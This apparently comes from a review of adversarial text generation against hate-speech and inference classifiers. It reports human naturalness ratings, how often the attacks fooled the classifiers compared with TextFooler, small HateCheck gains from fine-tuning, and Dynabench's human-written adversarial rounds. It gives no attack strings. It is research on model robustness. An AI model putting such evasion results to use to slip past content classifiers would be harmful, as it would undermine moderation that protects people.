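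Human judges supplied the correct labels and rated how natural the texts were. In hate speech detection, they judged 73% of the texts from the best version natural, compared with 53% of TextFooler's. In inference, the figures were 89% and 57%. The more natural texts were much less effective as attacks, as 21% of the hate speech examples fooled the target classifier, compared with 69% of TextFooler's.

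Gabriel and colleagues then fine-tuned each classifier on 150 of the generated examples. The hate speech classifier's score on HateCheck, a suite of tests for specific weaknesses, rose from 55.0 to 56.7, compared with 55.6 after training on TextFooler's examples. For the inference classifier, tested on SNLI-Hard, no kind of example changed the score by more than 0.13 points. A gain of 1.7 points from so few examples is promising, but it could be within the normal variation between training runs, which they do not report.

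Text written by people improved HateCheck scores much more, but with far more data. On Dynabench, trained analysts spent four rounds writing text to fool a hate speech classifier, and the collection grew to about 41,000 examples. For about half of the entries in the later rounds, they also made a small change that reversed the label, so that the classifier could not rely on a single word. Kiela and colleagues report that the final model scored 94% on HateCheck. They had no comparison model trained on the same amount of ordinary text. HateCheck consists of tests written to probe known weaknesses, so the score is not evidence of how the model would do on posts from an unfamiliar website.
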